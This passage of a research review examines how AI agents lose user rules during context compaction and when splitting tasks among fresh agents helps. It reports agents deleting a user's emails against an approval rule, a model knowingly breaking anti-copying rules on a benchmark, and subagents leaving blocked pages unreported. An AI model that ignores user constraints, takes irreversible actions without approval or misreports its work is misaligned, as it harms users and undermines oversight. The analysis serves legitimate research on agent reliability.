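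Compliance was 73.4% with the full history and the rule at the start, and 31.8% after compaction, barely better than without the rule. Having the rule could raise compliance by about 72 points, but placing it at the start of a long history removed 26 of those points, and compaction removed another 42.

The results were less drastic for rules that people had written for real projects. Wang and colleagues found 126 such rules in GitHub issues, where developers describe bugs and request changes. No compaction method kept more than 28.6% of them, but models still chose the compliant option out of two in at least 80% of cases after compaction. The rate was 80.2% even with the token-deleting method, which kept under 1% of the rules. Many of these rules may ask for something a model would do anyway, or the rest of the history may have hinted at them.

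### Storing rules apart from the summary

Wang and colleagues propose leaving the summary as it is and keeping the rules in a separate list. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, reads each user message as it arrives and adds any lasting instruction to the list. At each compaction, the software places the list after the summary.

The list contained 94% of the rules for the tool-use histories, 95% for research and 90% for the conversations. The summaries alone had kept an average of 12%, 5% and 1%. Compliance on two-option questions rose from about 54%, close to chance, to between 93% and 96%. Reading the user messages took at most 13 seconds per 100,000 tokens.

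However, the test suited the extractor, because each rule was explicitly worded to apply for the rest of the session, and the extractor is designed to find such rules. Its prompt instructs the model to keep instructions that would still apply if the user raised an unrelated topic several turns later, and to leave out anything that concerns only the current task. Yue's rule was about one inbox, so the extractor might well have left it out, but the inbox experiment didn't include the extractor. The extractor missed rules about permitted actions more often than any other kind, at 12%.

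A rule can also stay in storage after it stops applying. A rule that holds "until I tell you to" expires when the user gives approval, but Wang and colleagues describe how the extractor adds rules and not how it removes them.

A simpler option is to keep the user's messages word for word. Salle and colleagues mention an earlier comparison of compaction methods in which the original task prompt always stayed in the context, so its rules couldn't disappear. This would take up little space in the research sessions, which had a single user message, but the conversations averaged 257 user messages, which would soon fill the space that compaction is meant to free.

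Neither option ensures that the agent obeys the rule. In the 13 sessions where the agent deleted emails after the rule was restated, it already had the information a stored list would have provided. If the delete tool had required the user's confirmation, the agent could not have deleted any email without it, regardless of what the summary contained.

### Repeated summaries in stronger models

Wang and colleagues tested mostly small or open models. In October 2026, Salle and colleagues published tests of Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were among the strongest models earlier that year. The agents worked for hours on tasks such as reproducing a research paper from scratch.

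Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the two strongest models that compacted regularly, each scored about the same whether compaction came at 160,000 tokens or at 380,000. Only GPT-5.3-Codex clearly did worse, falling from about 0.60 to 0.38 on the research papers at the lowest threshold. Gemini rarely filled its context enough to trigger compaction. Salle and colleagues attribute the stable scores to the files that agents leave on disk. After compaction, an agent can reread its code to see how far it has come, but a rule from the chat may not be in any file.

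They tested this explanation on ProgramBench, in which an agent rebuilds a program from its documentation and a copy that it can run but not read. The first user message sets three rules: no copying of the original, no internet access, and no solution derived from the original or wrapped around it. A judge model checked how many of these rules each summary restated. On average, the first summary in a run left out 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth left out 1.93, and the thirtieth left out 2.65.

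| Model | Rules missing per summary (of 3) | Summaries missing all three |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 | 25% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 | 80% |

Part of the rise in omitted rules over a run may come from the mix of models. With compaction at 160,000 tokens, the two GPT models compacted an average of 15 and 28 times per run across the benchmarks, while Claude compacted about five times. The later averages therefore come mostly from GPT summaries, which omit more rules than Claude's from the start. Omissions can still be expected to accumulate, because nothing in the later contexts restates a missing rule.

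The summary prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist, so a summary that omits the rules breaks an instruction the model has just received. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary focuses on what it needs to continue, and an agent can continue without a ban on copying.

#### Rules from real sessions

Salle and colleagues also examined 44 sessions in which people had worked with the coding agent Claude Code. They used a language model to extract 269 user rules that were still in force just before a compaction, and a judge model to check whether the next summary kept them. The summaries lost 19% of the rules according to this judge and 24.5% according to a second one.

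The summaries lost only 6.2% of the requirements about what to build, but 35.9% of the instructions about how to work, such as pausing for review between phases, and 36.8% of the exclusions, such as leaving a certain file alone. Yue's rule to wait for approval was an instruction about how to work.

The 81% isn't directly comparable to the 17% in CONPACT because the tests differ in several ways. Over a third of the rules from real sessions described the product, and a summary of unfinished work naturally mentions such rules. The judge also accepted a rule if the summary clearly implied it, whereas in CONPACT the summary had to state it.

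### Lost rules and broken rules

Salle and colleagues write that cheating on ProgramBench began before the first compaction, so rules lost in compaction can't explain why it started. Their detailed counts for two of the tasks support this for Claude Opus 4.6. In 10 of the 12 runs where it broke a rule, it did so before any compaction, typically within the first 30 or so of about 1,400 steps.

By contrast, only 1 of GPT-5.4's 11 violating runs and none of GPT-5.3-Codex's 10 had a breach before the first compaction. In 15 of these 21 runs, the first breach followed a summary that had left out the broken rule. But these models' summaries left out most rules nearly every time, so a breach would usually follow such a summary even if the omission had no effect.

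Salle and colleagues therefore compared how often agents broke rules after each summary, using only runs without an earlier breach. Agents broke a rule before the next summary in 23 of 3,940 cases (0.6%) where the summary had left it out, and in 3 of 1,040 (0.3%) where the summary had restated it. In the real coding sessions, agents broke 7 of the 24 lost rules that became relevant again (29%), compared with 26 of 137 kept rules (19%). Both differences could be due to chance.

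These counts allow a rough estimate of how many breaches came from rule loss. In the inbox experiment, 28 of the 75 sessions without the rule had deletions. At the 8% rate found in sessions with the rule, only six would have. By this estimate, rule loss accounts for 22 of the 30 sessions with deletions. Using the condition with the restated rule for comparison gives 17, which is still more than half.

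By the same calculation, rule loss accounts for only two or three of the 33 breaches in the real coding sessions. The summary still contained the rule in 26 of the 33. One reason for the contrast is that the inbox summaries lost the rule three quarters of the time, while the coding summaries lost about a fifth of their rules. Another is that the inbox rule forbade the action the task was leading up to.

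Of the 26 breaches of kept rules, 18 concerned features or exact values, where the agent may have built something incorrectly rather than neglected the rule. Agents broke 4 of the 38 instructions about procedure and exclusions that the summary had kept, and 4 of the 13 that it had lost. Claude's early cheating on ProgramBench doesn't look like neglect. The rules were only a few dozen steps back, and copying the original program is an obvious shortcut, so the agent may have knowingly ignored them.

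If Yue's explanation is right, the deletion of her emails belongs with those that happened after the agent lost the rule. The strongest candidates for neglect are the 13 inbox sessions in which the user had just restated the rule, because the agent broke a rule that was plainly in its context. Wang and colleagues did not vary the number of rules or the complexity of the instructions, so it is unknown whether such breaches become more common under a heavier load.

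## A ledger task split among fresh agents

Compaction shortens an agent's context after it has filled up. A developer can instead divide the work in advance among several agents, each starting with a fresh context and a short note from the one before. Each handoff can lose information, as a compaction summary can, but each agent has far less text to handle. Anchan and Sen, who also ran the padded-context pilot, built a mathematical model of this trade-off and tested it on a bookkeeping task.

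### The cost of context and the cost of a handoff

Their cost model treats a task as a chain of *L* steps, all of which must succeed. Each step is one call to a language model, and it fails with a probability *ε* that depends on the number of tokens in the context. A single agent keeps everything it has read and written. If the task description takes up *c*₀ tokens and each step adds *k* more, the context at step *t* contains

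*c* = *c*₀ + *kt*

The probability that the whole task succeeds is the product of the success probabilities of the steps. Sums are easier to work with than products, so Anchan and Sen use the log-loss of each step:

*g*(*c*) = −ln(1 − *ε*(*c*))

A step that fails 1% of the time has a log-loss of about 0.01, and one that fails half the time has a log-loss of 0.69. If the log-losses of all the steps add up to *G*, the task succeeds with probability e⁻ᴳ.

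Splitting the task changes this total in two ways. A fresh agent's context contains only the task description, a summary of *s* tokens and its own steps, so it avoids the extra log-loss that a long context would have caused. But the summary may leave out something the next agent needs, which adds *h* to the total at every handoff. Splitting lowers the total when the log-loss avoided over the whole task is greater than the amount added by all the handoffs.

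#### A worked example

Suppose an agent reconciles a ledger, one transaction per step. The task description has 1,000 tokens, each transaction adds 400, and a summary has 300. Each handoff costs 0.02, about the same as a step with a 2% failure rate. Log-loss rises in a straight line with the context:

*g*(*c*) = 0.002 + 0.000005*c*

Anchan and Sen chose these numbers for illustration. With these numbers, a single agent fails about 1% of the time on the first transaction, 5% on the 22nd and 19% on the 100th.

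Now suppose that a fresh agent takes over after every transaction. It always has 1,700 tokens in its context, while a single agent at step *t* has 400(*t* − 1) − 300 tokens more than that. Multiplying this difference by the slope of 0.000005 gives the log-loss that the fresh agent avoids:

0.002(*t* − 1) − 0.0015

At the second step this is only 0.0005, far less than the 0.02 that the handoff costs. From the 12th step on, each handoff saves more than it costs. By then the earlier handoffs have put the split system behind, and it takes until step 22 to catch up. In general, with *λ* for the slope, one-step agents win when

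*L* > 2(*h* + *λs*) / (*λk*)

Here the right-hand side is 2 × 0.0215 / 0.002 = 21.5. A single agent should therefore handle ledgers of up to 21 transactions. At 22 transactions, the split system succeeds slightly more often, at 52.2% compared with 51.7%.

Handing off after every transaction is wasteful, however. If each agent takes *m* steps, the handoff cost per step falls to about *h*/*m*, while the cost of the context that builds up within each agent's share rises to about *λkm*/2 per step. The sum of the two is smallest when

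*m* = √(2*h* / (*λk*)) = √(0.04 / 0.002) ≈ 4.5

Each agent should thus take four or five transactions. The table applies the same equations to a ledger of 100 transactions.

| Transactions per agent | Handoffs | Total log-loss | Chance of success |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 99 | 3.03 | 4.8% |
| 4 | 24 | 1.82 | 16.1% |
| 5 | 19 | 1.82 | 16.2% |
| 10 | 9 | 2.12 | 12.1% |
| 20 | 4 | 3.00 | 5.0% |
| 100 | 0 | 10.80 | 0.002% |

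The size of the shares also moves the crossover. With five transactions per agent, splitting already wins on a ledger of eight.

#### What the cost model assumes

The most important assumption is that steps fail independently, given the length of the context, but real errors often affect one another. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) put errors into a model's earlier answers and found that these made later answers worse, even after accounting for context length. This happened in larger models too. An error rate measured during a task therefore mixes the effect of a long context with the effect of visible mistakes. A fresh context removes most of both effects, though a mistake can still reach the next agent through the note.

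Dependence between steps can also raise the success rate above the product of the step rates if failures cluster on a few hard ledgers. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026), a pilot study of sales-tax decisions, notes that actual accuracy can be higher or lower than that product.

Anchan and Sen also assume that a longer context never lowers the error rate, that every step adds the same amount of text, and that every handoff carries the same penalty. If context length has no effect on errors, as Tran and Kiela assume when they argue for single agents, a fresh agent has no advantage and splitting the task never helps. If the error rate rises and then levels off, the result can depend on how many steps each agent gets. In one such case, one-step agents never catch up with the single agent, while two-step agents beat it on every task of 28 steps or more.

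### The ledger experiment

To test the cost model, Anchan and Sen generated ledgers with an opening balance of 50,000. They again used gpt-oss-20b, which had to report the exact balance after each transaction. The ledgers contained deposits, withdrawals, percentage fees, holds (which set an amount aside), releases (which return it) and reversals (which undo a deposit or withdrawal). A release or reversal came three to twelve transactions after the entry it referred to and gave only that entry's identifier, so the agent had to find the amount in its context or in a note. Memo lines without digits brought each transaction to about 400 tokens.

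The single agent worked through the whole ledger in one conversation. In the split system, each agent handled five transactions and then wrote a note of up to about 300 tokens for the next. The note had to contain the balance, all open holds, and the identifiers and amounts of the last twelve transactions. A correct note therefore held everything the next agent could need, which made this task unusually well suited to handoffs.

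A step counted as correct if the reported balance changed by the right amount, even if the balance was already wrong. This scoring doesn't work for fees, because they are a percentage of the balance, so a wrong balance produces a wrong fee. In the split system, fee errors rose from 7% in the first ten transactions to 72% after the fiftieth, although the contexts had not grown. When the preceding balance was correct, the fee error rate barely changed. Anchan and Sen therefore left fees out of their cost estimates and their main score, and scored the final balance separately.

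#### Measuring the two costs

In the single agent's 17,000 steps, errors became more frequent as its context grew. Without the fees, its error rate rose from 2.1% with less than 2,000 tokens of context to 68% with 36,000 to 45,000 tokens. Part of this increase came from a limit of 512 tokens per call. The model reasoned at greater length as its context grew, and 5.1% of its calls hit the limit and counted as failures. Excluding those calls lowers the highest error rate to 60%.

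To measure how much a handoff hurts performance, Anchan and Sen used 100 other ledgers. On each, one agent processed twelve transactions. The next five were then processed twice, once by the same agent in the same conversation and once by a fresh agent with a note. The continuing agent made errors on 5.2% of steps and the fresh agent on 2.0%, but the continuing agent had about 6,200 tokens in its context and the fresh agent only 1,600. Given that difference, the fresh agent should have done slightly better than it did. The shortfall is 0.026 in log-loss over its share of the ledger. One note in 100 also did not state the balance correctly, which adds 0.010.

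The total of 0.036 means that each handoff lowers the chance of success by about 3.5%. The estimate is rough, with a 95% interval from −0.10 to 0.18, so the true value could be zero or five times as high. But the estimates for three note lengths follow the expected order, falling from 0.077 for notes averaging 137 tokens to 0.015 for notes averaging 255.

#### Predictions and results

From these figures, Anchan and Sen calculated that the split system should start to outperform the other at 10 transactions, with an uncertainty range of 6 to 27. They compared the two systems on 100 ledgers at each of three lengths. In the table, "all steps" means that every step was right, not counting the fees, and that every note passed on the balance unchanged.

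| Transactions | System | All steps, predicted | All steps, observed | Final balance correct |
|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 | Single agent | 46% | 50% | 49% |
| 20 | Split | 61% | 69% | 64% |
| 50 | Single agent | 1% | 6% | 4% |
| 50 | Split | 27% | 24% | 18% |
| 100 | Single agent | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 100 | Split | 7% | 11% | 10% |

The split system had the higher success rate at all three ledger lengths, and each difference was statistically significant. The predictions for both systems were within 9 percentage points of the results, but the relative error was large for the longest ledgers, where the split system succeeded more than 1.5 times as often as predicted.

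Only the split system's success rates tested the calculation, because the error rates it used came from the single agent's own runs. This test was not fully blind, because Anchan and Sen settled on the method of analysis after all the runs were complete, although the calculation used no results from the split system.

They also did not test the crossover, since their shortest ledgers were twice the predicted length. It would be hard to observe, because the single agent should do better only on ledgers of six to nine transactions, where the difference would be tiny. Each agent in the split system takes five transactions, so the two systems are identical on ledgers of five or fewer.

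The experiment used one small model at low reasoning effort. A model that handles long contexts better should have a later crossover, but nobody has yet repeated the experiment with a stronger model. Splitting the task also reduced the number of input tokens. At 100 transactions, the split system processed 0.2 million per ledger, while the single agent processed about 2 million because it reread its growing context at every step. Both wrote about 10,000 tokens. The split system still got the final balance wrong on 90% of these ledgers.

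### A million steps without a summary

Small handoff losses add up over a long task. At a loss of 0.036 per handoff, 28 handoffs alone would reduce the chance of success to about 37%. A task with a million handoffs can succeed only if the loss per handoff is almost zero.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) did this with the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Each move went to a fresh agent running gpt-4.1-mini, a small model without special training in reasoning. The agent's prompt contained the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the position of every disk. The agent replied with its move and the new position, and both went into the next agent's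 prompt. The next move doesn't depend on anything else in the history, so a correct handoff contains all the history the next agent needs.

To catch errors, Meyerson and colleagues sampled several answers for each move until one answer was *k* votes ahead of any other. If each answer is right with probability *p*, errors are independent and there is only one wrong alternative, the vote picks the right move with probability

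1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ)

If one answer in 1,000 is wrong, roughly the rate they measured for short answers, the system would complete the whole puzzle about 35% of the time with a lead of two votes, and 99.9% of the time with the lead of three that they used. They also discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, since these often came from confused reasoning. The system completed the puzzle without error. In earlier tests, the best models available at the time had failed beyond five or six disks when they worked alone.

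#### When the same step keeps failing

Voting works only if repeated attempts at a move don't keep producing the same error. In two preliminary runs over 10,000 moves, no move went wrong both times, although one move in the full run needed 18 votes.

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found that this method fails on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two blocks of pieces have to swap places on a line. Most moves were easy, but models got a few wrong more than half the time. On those moves, taking more votes only reinforces the wrong answer, and the next agent can't notice the mistake because it has no history.

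With one agent per move and voting, GPT-5.2 solved the puzzle in 100% of runs with 14 pieces per block, 0% with 15, and 96% with 16. The 16-piece puzzle takes more moves than the 15-piece one, so particular moves mattered more than the total number. Pushkin and Abbé then had agents plan eight moves ahead whenever the votes disagreed, checking the plans against the moves already made. This raised success with 15 pieces to 100%. An agent can therefore have too little context as well as too much, and a calculation based only on length and handoffs doesn't account for this.

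#### Handoffs outside puzzles

The complete state of most working agents' tasks is harder to pass on than the positions of 20 disks. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (He, 2026) estimates from 1,012 annotated runs of multi-agent systems that about one briefing in 16 sends the next agent off course. This is a loss of about 0.06 in the units of the ledger experiment, nearly twice the loss from a ledger note.

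He also found that when a search returned a single result, research agents mentioned it in their next turn only 57% of the time. From the two figures, He calculates that each extra layer of agents keeps only about 54% of the findings. This probably overstates the loss, because an agent may leave out a useless result on purpose. The briefing estimate also comes mainly from two of the systems. Still, the ledger notes probably did well partly because Anchan and Sen could say in advance exactly what each note had to contain.

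### Splitting by investor

In the ledger task and the puzzles, each step needs the result of the one before. Other tasks have parts that agents can work on in parallel. Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, built 588 such problems from real share prices. Each includes 30 days of prices for several companies and the trades of two to six investors. The task is to find which investor could have reached a given profit or loss on the earliest or latest date.

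In the expert-designed split, one agent turns the question into a structured list of investors and targets. For each investor, a second agent finds the relevant trades and prices, and a third calculates the profit so far and the price still needed. An ordinary program runs these agents for all investors in parallel and compares the results. The baseline is the majority vote over five answers from a single model.

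| Model | Single model, five votes | Expert split | Cost, single model | Cost, expert split |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 | 57.0% | 96.5% | $478 | $555 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.1% | 36.1% | $15 | $5 |
| GPT-4o | 22.1% | 22.6% | $170 | $245 |

Jwalapuram and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's result to persistent errors in retrieval and calculation. This agrees with the cost model, in which splitting the task removes only the errors that a long context adds. If an agent often misreads a table or miscalculates even with a short context, fresh agents will make the same mistakes.

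GPT-5's 39.5-point gain is harder to interpret. The experts built a method for solving the problem into the system and left the final comparison to a program, while the single model had to find a method and make the comparison itself. The paper gives one estimate of about 4,300 tokens for the average problem, but elsewhere mentions more than 50,000. If the lower figure is right, long context is unlikely to explain most of the gain. A fairer test would give the single model the same method and program.

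How the experts divided the task mattered. Six frameworks that design their own multi-agent systems did far worse with GPT-5 on the same problems. The best scored about 63%, and the worst scored 20%, well below the single model. *When to Use Subagents* (2026) proves that dividing a task at a single link between two parts never raises the total cost of context, but the proof assumes that the full course of the task is known in advance. The experts knew how each investor's calculation would run, while the automated frameworks had to work it out.

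### Side constraints in a split task

The ledger experiment, the million-step puzzle and the investor task all measure whether the work is correct, not whether agents obey side constraints.

Splitting could help with such rules if every agent receives them again at the start of its share, because the rules would then stay close to the work. Anchan and Sen applied their cost model to the pilot's combined rate of missing answer lines and wrong numbers. With an assumed handoff cost of 0.02, one-step agents would do better from step 103 at 400 tokens per step, and from step 20 at 2,000 tokens per step. They have not tested either prediction with a split system.

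Splitting a task among fresh agents reduces context load, but instruction load stays the same if every agent receives all the rules. If five agents in turn work on the online shop's delivery code, each still has to follow all twelve of the project's rules. Dividing the task by kind of work can reduce instruction load too. In the investor task, for example, the agent that looks up prices needs no instructions for calculating profits. But this may help little if models, like people, already keep distinct parts of a task separate.

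Splitting a task can also separate a rule from the facts that show when it applies. *Governance at the Boundary* (2026) tested this on 100 variants of identity and money-laundering checks, with ten policy rules that a program could verify. Dividing the work among several components reduced compliance because facts got lost between them. The study measured this loss at 56% to 85% for a 32-billion-parameter model, but only 3% to 6% for gpt-4.1-mini.

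The same could happen to the changelog rule. Suppose one agent repairs the delivery-date function and another, with all twelve rules in its context, prepares the commit. If the note says only "fixed a rounding error", the second agent may not realise that customers will see different dates. It would then pass a recall probe but still leave out the changelog line. The breach would look like goal neglect, but the agent would have lacked a fact about the change.

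## Searches delegated to subagents

Like the investor problems, a search for several unrelated facts divides easily into parts. An orchestrator can give each question to its own subagent and collect the answers, so web search ought to suit delegation well. Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues tested this in *Lost in Delegation* (November 2026).

### The same questions with and without subagents

Each prompt asked for up to five facts of one kind: the release years of books, the ages of Nobel laureates when they won, countries' growth rates, or the launch years of products. Half of the question sets covered older facts, and the rest covered facts from after the models' training data ended.

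The single agent searched the web itself. Under forced delegation, an orchestrator without web access had to pass each item to a subagent. Under optional delegation, it could also answer from memory, which it did for 21% of items. The subagents ran the same model as the orchestrator, started with a fresh context and returned only their final answers. The four models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-30B, all from 2025. The table shows the average share of facts they got right.

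| Setup | Older facts | Recent facts |
|---|---:|---:|
| No web search | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| Single agent | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Forced delegation | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Optional delegation | 0.74 | 0.64 |

Forced delegation did worse than the single agent in 21 of the 32 combinations of model, question set and period, better in 10 and equally well in one. If each outcome were a coin toss, a split at least this uneven would happen about 7% of the time, so the count alone is weak evidence.

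The size of some losses is more convincing. GPT-5's score on recent growth rates fell from 0.89 as a single agent to 0.35 under forced delegation, and its score on recent books fell from 0.91 to 0.60. These two results account for more than half of the average gap on recent facts. Qwen, the smallest model, did better with forced delegation in six of its eight comparisons.

A shortage of searches is unlikely to explain the losses. For five books, the single agent could make 10 searches, while the orchestrator could call subagents 10 times, with up to two searches per call. However, the single agent could spend most of its searches on one difficult title, whereas a subagent had to stop after two.

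The prompts were also short. Looking up five facts may not fill enough of the context to reach the crossover point in Anchan and Sen's cost model.

### How correct answers got lost

Orchestrators often added details when writing assignments for subagents. One user asked about *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel by Abby Jimenez. GPT-5 told its subagent to find the release year of the Lord Huron song of the same name. The subagent correctly gave the song's release year, 2015, but the user had asked about the novel.

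When GPT-5 was forced to delegate and specified whether a title was a book, a film or something else, it was right 93% of the time for older books and 6% for recent ones. When it searched the web itself, the figures for its first query were 91% and 63%. The prompts seem to have left out the medium, so adding "these are all books" might have prevented many of these errors.

A single agent can drop a bad guess when the search results contradict it, but a subagent receives the guess as part of its assignment. GPT-5 asked one subagent for the release year of a film called *The Calamity Club*, which is a 2026 novel. The subagent came across the novel three times in its search results but still guessed 1913, and the orchestrator passed that year on to the user.

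#### Failures that went unreported

Websites sometimes block automated visitors. When this happened to a single agent, it still got 73% of the affected items right, compared with 54% under forced delegation and 52% under optional delegation. The comparison is loose because each system chose its own pages and was blocked on different items. But the single agent received the refusal directly and could try another site, while the orchestrator received only its subagent's report. In one case, an orchestrator told a subagent to use the World Bank's website, which blocked it. The subagent didn't report this, and the orchestrator kept sending requests that were blocked in the same way.

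#### Correct answers that orchestrators doubted

Orchestrators also questioned correct answers. A gpt-oss subagent correctly reported that *A Gathering of Shadows* came out in 2016, but the orchestrator gave the year as 2022 in its reasoning and concluded, "Subagent is wrong."

The orchestrator openly challenged only 0.2% to 0.3% of correct answers in this way. More often, it assigned the same question again, after 6.4% of correct answers about older facts and 8.8% of those about recent ones. Some checking is sensible when an orchestrator sees an answer without its evidence, but checking uses up calls.

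### Two added instructions

Stojanovska and colleagues tried to fix some of these problems with extra instructions that told subagents to report any page they could not open. On recent growth rates, this raised GPT-5's score from 0.35 to 0.44 under forced delegation, still far below the single agent's 0.89. For gpt-oss-120b, the score fell from 0.73 to 0.64.

They also told agents not to repeat a search in different words, a side constraint that had almost no effect. The share of consecutive searches that repeated the previous search fell from 19.4% to 17.7% for Qwen and rose from 4.4% to 6.6% for GPT-5. Without a recall probe, these breaches can't count as goal neglect. An agent could also know the rule and still misjudge whether two searches are equivalent.

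They didn't test an instruction not to add details to assignments, because some added details help. For example, naming Kristen Ashley as the author of *Sebring* helped a subagent find the right book.

### Why a message can't add information

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a general reason to expect losses when agents communicate through messages. It rests on the data processing inequality, a theorem from information theory:

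*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*)

*Y* is the correct answer, *C* is everything a single agent has in its context, and *M* is a message written from *C*. *I* measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The inequality means that a message can't contain more information about the answer than the context it came from.

The idea behind the proof is that anyone with the full context could write the same message and answer from it alone, so they can always do at least as well as someone who receives only the message.

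The theorem assumes an ideal reader, who uses everything in a context however long it is. It also assumes that the single agent has all the information the other agents had. If five subagents read fifty web pages and a single agent reads ten, the theorem doesn't determine which will do better.

#### Equal thinking budgets

Multi-agent systems often do better simply because they write more reasoning. Tran and Kiela therefore gave each system the same maximum number of reasoning tokens per question, shared among its agents. They tested Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and two Gemini 2.5 models on questions that require combining several facts, and the models had no web search.

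The table gives average accuracy for the single agent and three of the five multi-agent designs. In the sequential design, a planner divides the question into steps for a chain of agents. With parallel subtasks, agents work on separate parts at the same time, as subagents do. In a debate, two agents answer the question and then criticise each other's answers.

| Reasoning tokens | Single agent | Sequential | Parallel subtasks | Debate |
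|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 0.290 | 0.364 | 0.322 | 0.370 |
| 1,000 | 0.418 | 0.379 | 0.369 | 0.388 |
| 10,000 | 0.426 | 0.387 | 0.399 | 0.420 |

With 100 tokens, models had too little room to reason at all. At every budget of 500 tokens or more, the single agent had the highest average, though its lead over debate was tiny at 10,000.

The budgets were upper limits that systems didn't have to reach. With a limit of 1,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote about twice as much visible reasoning in the sequential design as it did alone, but got fewer answers right. The sequential agents considered more people and places but strayed further from the question. In 23 of the 124 cases where only the single agent was right, the correct answer appeared in the sequential agents' reasoning but not in their final answer.

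#### When the context is corrupted

Real models do not use their context perfectly, so Tran and Kiela predicted that the single agent would lose its lead if the context became hard enough to use. They tested this with Qwen3-30B by damaging the text before either system read it. When they masked 70% of the tokens or replaced them with random ones, the sequential design did better than the single agent. At 30%, the single agent was still ahead.

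The single agent kept a small lead when Tran and Kiela deleted 70% of the tokens instead. It also stayed ahead when they added irrelevant sentences on similar topics, which is closer to what an agent's context looks like after hours of work. They conclude that splitting helps most when misleading text is hard to tell from relevant text, and that a longer context alone is not enough to make it help. In the ledger experiment, however, the single agent did worse simply as its own work, including its mistakes, accumulated.

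### Which tasks gain from more agents

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of organising agents with the same prompts, tools and computing budget. The largest gain over a single agent was 80.8%. But performance fell by up to 70%, as Anchan and Sen report, on planning tasks in which each step depends on the one before.

Performance also fell on tasks with many tools, such as business workflows with 16. Dividing a fixed number of tokens among several agents left each with too few to handle the tools. Gains from using several agents shrank as the single agent got better, since it made fewer errors for the others to prevent. Errors spread less in designs that checked each result before other agents used it.

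Kim and colleagues also fitted an equation to predict when more agents would help. It explained about 37% of the variation in new data, so a developer would still have to test both arrangements on their own task.

### Anthropic and Cognition

Two companies that build agents published apparently opposite advice within a day of each other in June 2025. Anthropic described the multi-agent system behind Claude's research feature. With Claude Opus 4 as the orchestrator and Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents, the system scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 alone on Anthropic's internal research test. One question asked for the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500. The multi-agent system found them by dividing up the search, while the single agent ran its searches one after another and failed.

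Anthropic, quoted by Willison, writes that "the essence of search is compression". Each subagent reads a great deal in its own context and passes on only what matters. Anthropic also attributes the success mainly to using enough tokens, and according to ByteByteGo's *How Anthropic Built a Multi-Agent Research System*, such systems use about 15 times as many as an ordinary chat. The result is therefore compatible with that of Tran and Kiela, who held the reasoning budget equal. ByteByteGo adds that such systems are less effective for closely connected work such as coding.

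Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, made the opposing case in *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2025). Yan imagines an orchestrator that has to build a copy of Flappy Bird. It asks one subagent for a background with green pipes and another for a bird. The first builds something that looks like Super Mario Bros., and the second builds a bird that moves nothing like the original. Giving both subagents the full original request might prevent these misunderstandings, but the bird and the background could still clash visually, because neither subagent can see what the other is doing.

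Yan drew two principles from this. Agents should share their full history, not just individual messages, and developers should remember that every action involves unstated decisions that may conflict with other agents' decisions. Yan advised using a single agent by default.

#### What changed by 2026

*Multi-Agents* (Yan, April 2026) reports that Cognition now uses several arrangements with more than one agent. In most of them, only one agent makes changes, and the others advise it. For example, a reviewing agent finds an average of two bugs in each set of changes proposed by Devin, the coding agent, and about 58% of these bugs are severe. The review works best when the reviewer hasn't seen the coding agent's history, which departs from the 2025 principle of sharing everything. But a reviewer that hasn't seen the user's instructions may object to something the user asked for, so the coding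 agent has to filter the reviewer's findings.

Cognition also lets one Devin manage others that each do part of a large project. Managers tend to give overly detailed orders about code they don't know well. They also act as if their subagents could see what they see. Subagents don't pass on discoveries that other agents need unless developers train or prompt them to. Yan gives no figures for these problems.

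Anthropic's products have also changed. According to Yan, Claude Code's subagents in June 2025 usually only answered questions and never worked in parallel with the main agent. *MS-Eval* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that by September 2026 Claude Code also offered general-purpose subagents for complex research and code changes. Yan adds that Anthropic has begun testing a feature that lets its smaller models consult larger ones. The two companies now differ less than their 2025 articles suggest, since both started with subagents that read and have since added some that write.

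### Delegation in office work

*MS-Eval* tests newer models on 166 office tasks, such as collecting course data and turning it into a spreadsheet, a presentation and an email. Ding, Wang and colleagues ran eight models with and without subagents. With subagents, the success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points for Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max, but fell by 4.2 points for Claude Sonnet 5 and 21.7 points for GPT-5.6 Sol.

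GPT-5.6 Sol used subagents in 93.5% of the tasks that annotators thought didn't need any. Of the 45 tasks that it solved alone but failed with subagents, 33 failed because an error or an unchecked result passed from one agent to others. In one, a subagent analysed teaching assistants' workloads in a few steps and returned a summary that left out necessary details. The subagents that wrote the spreadsheet and the email relied on that summary.

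Not all of the gains came from delegation. Kimi K3 solved 26 tasks with subagents available that it had failed without them, but it solved 13 of these without calling one. The extra instructions about delegation may have changed how it worked, or it may have succeeded by chance on a second attempt.

Ding, Wang and colleagues also gave DeepSeek V4 Flash an expert's plan of what to delegate and when. With the plan, its success rate was about the same as a single agent's. On the tasks it solved, it needed about 13% fewer sequential steps but cost more than three times as much.

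### Whether rules reach the subagents

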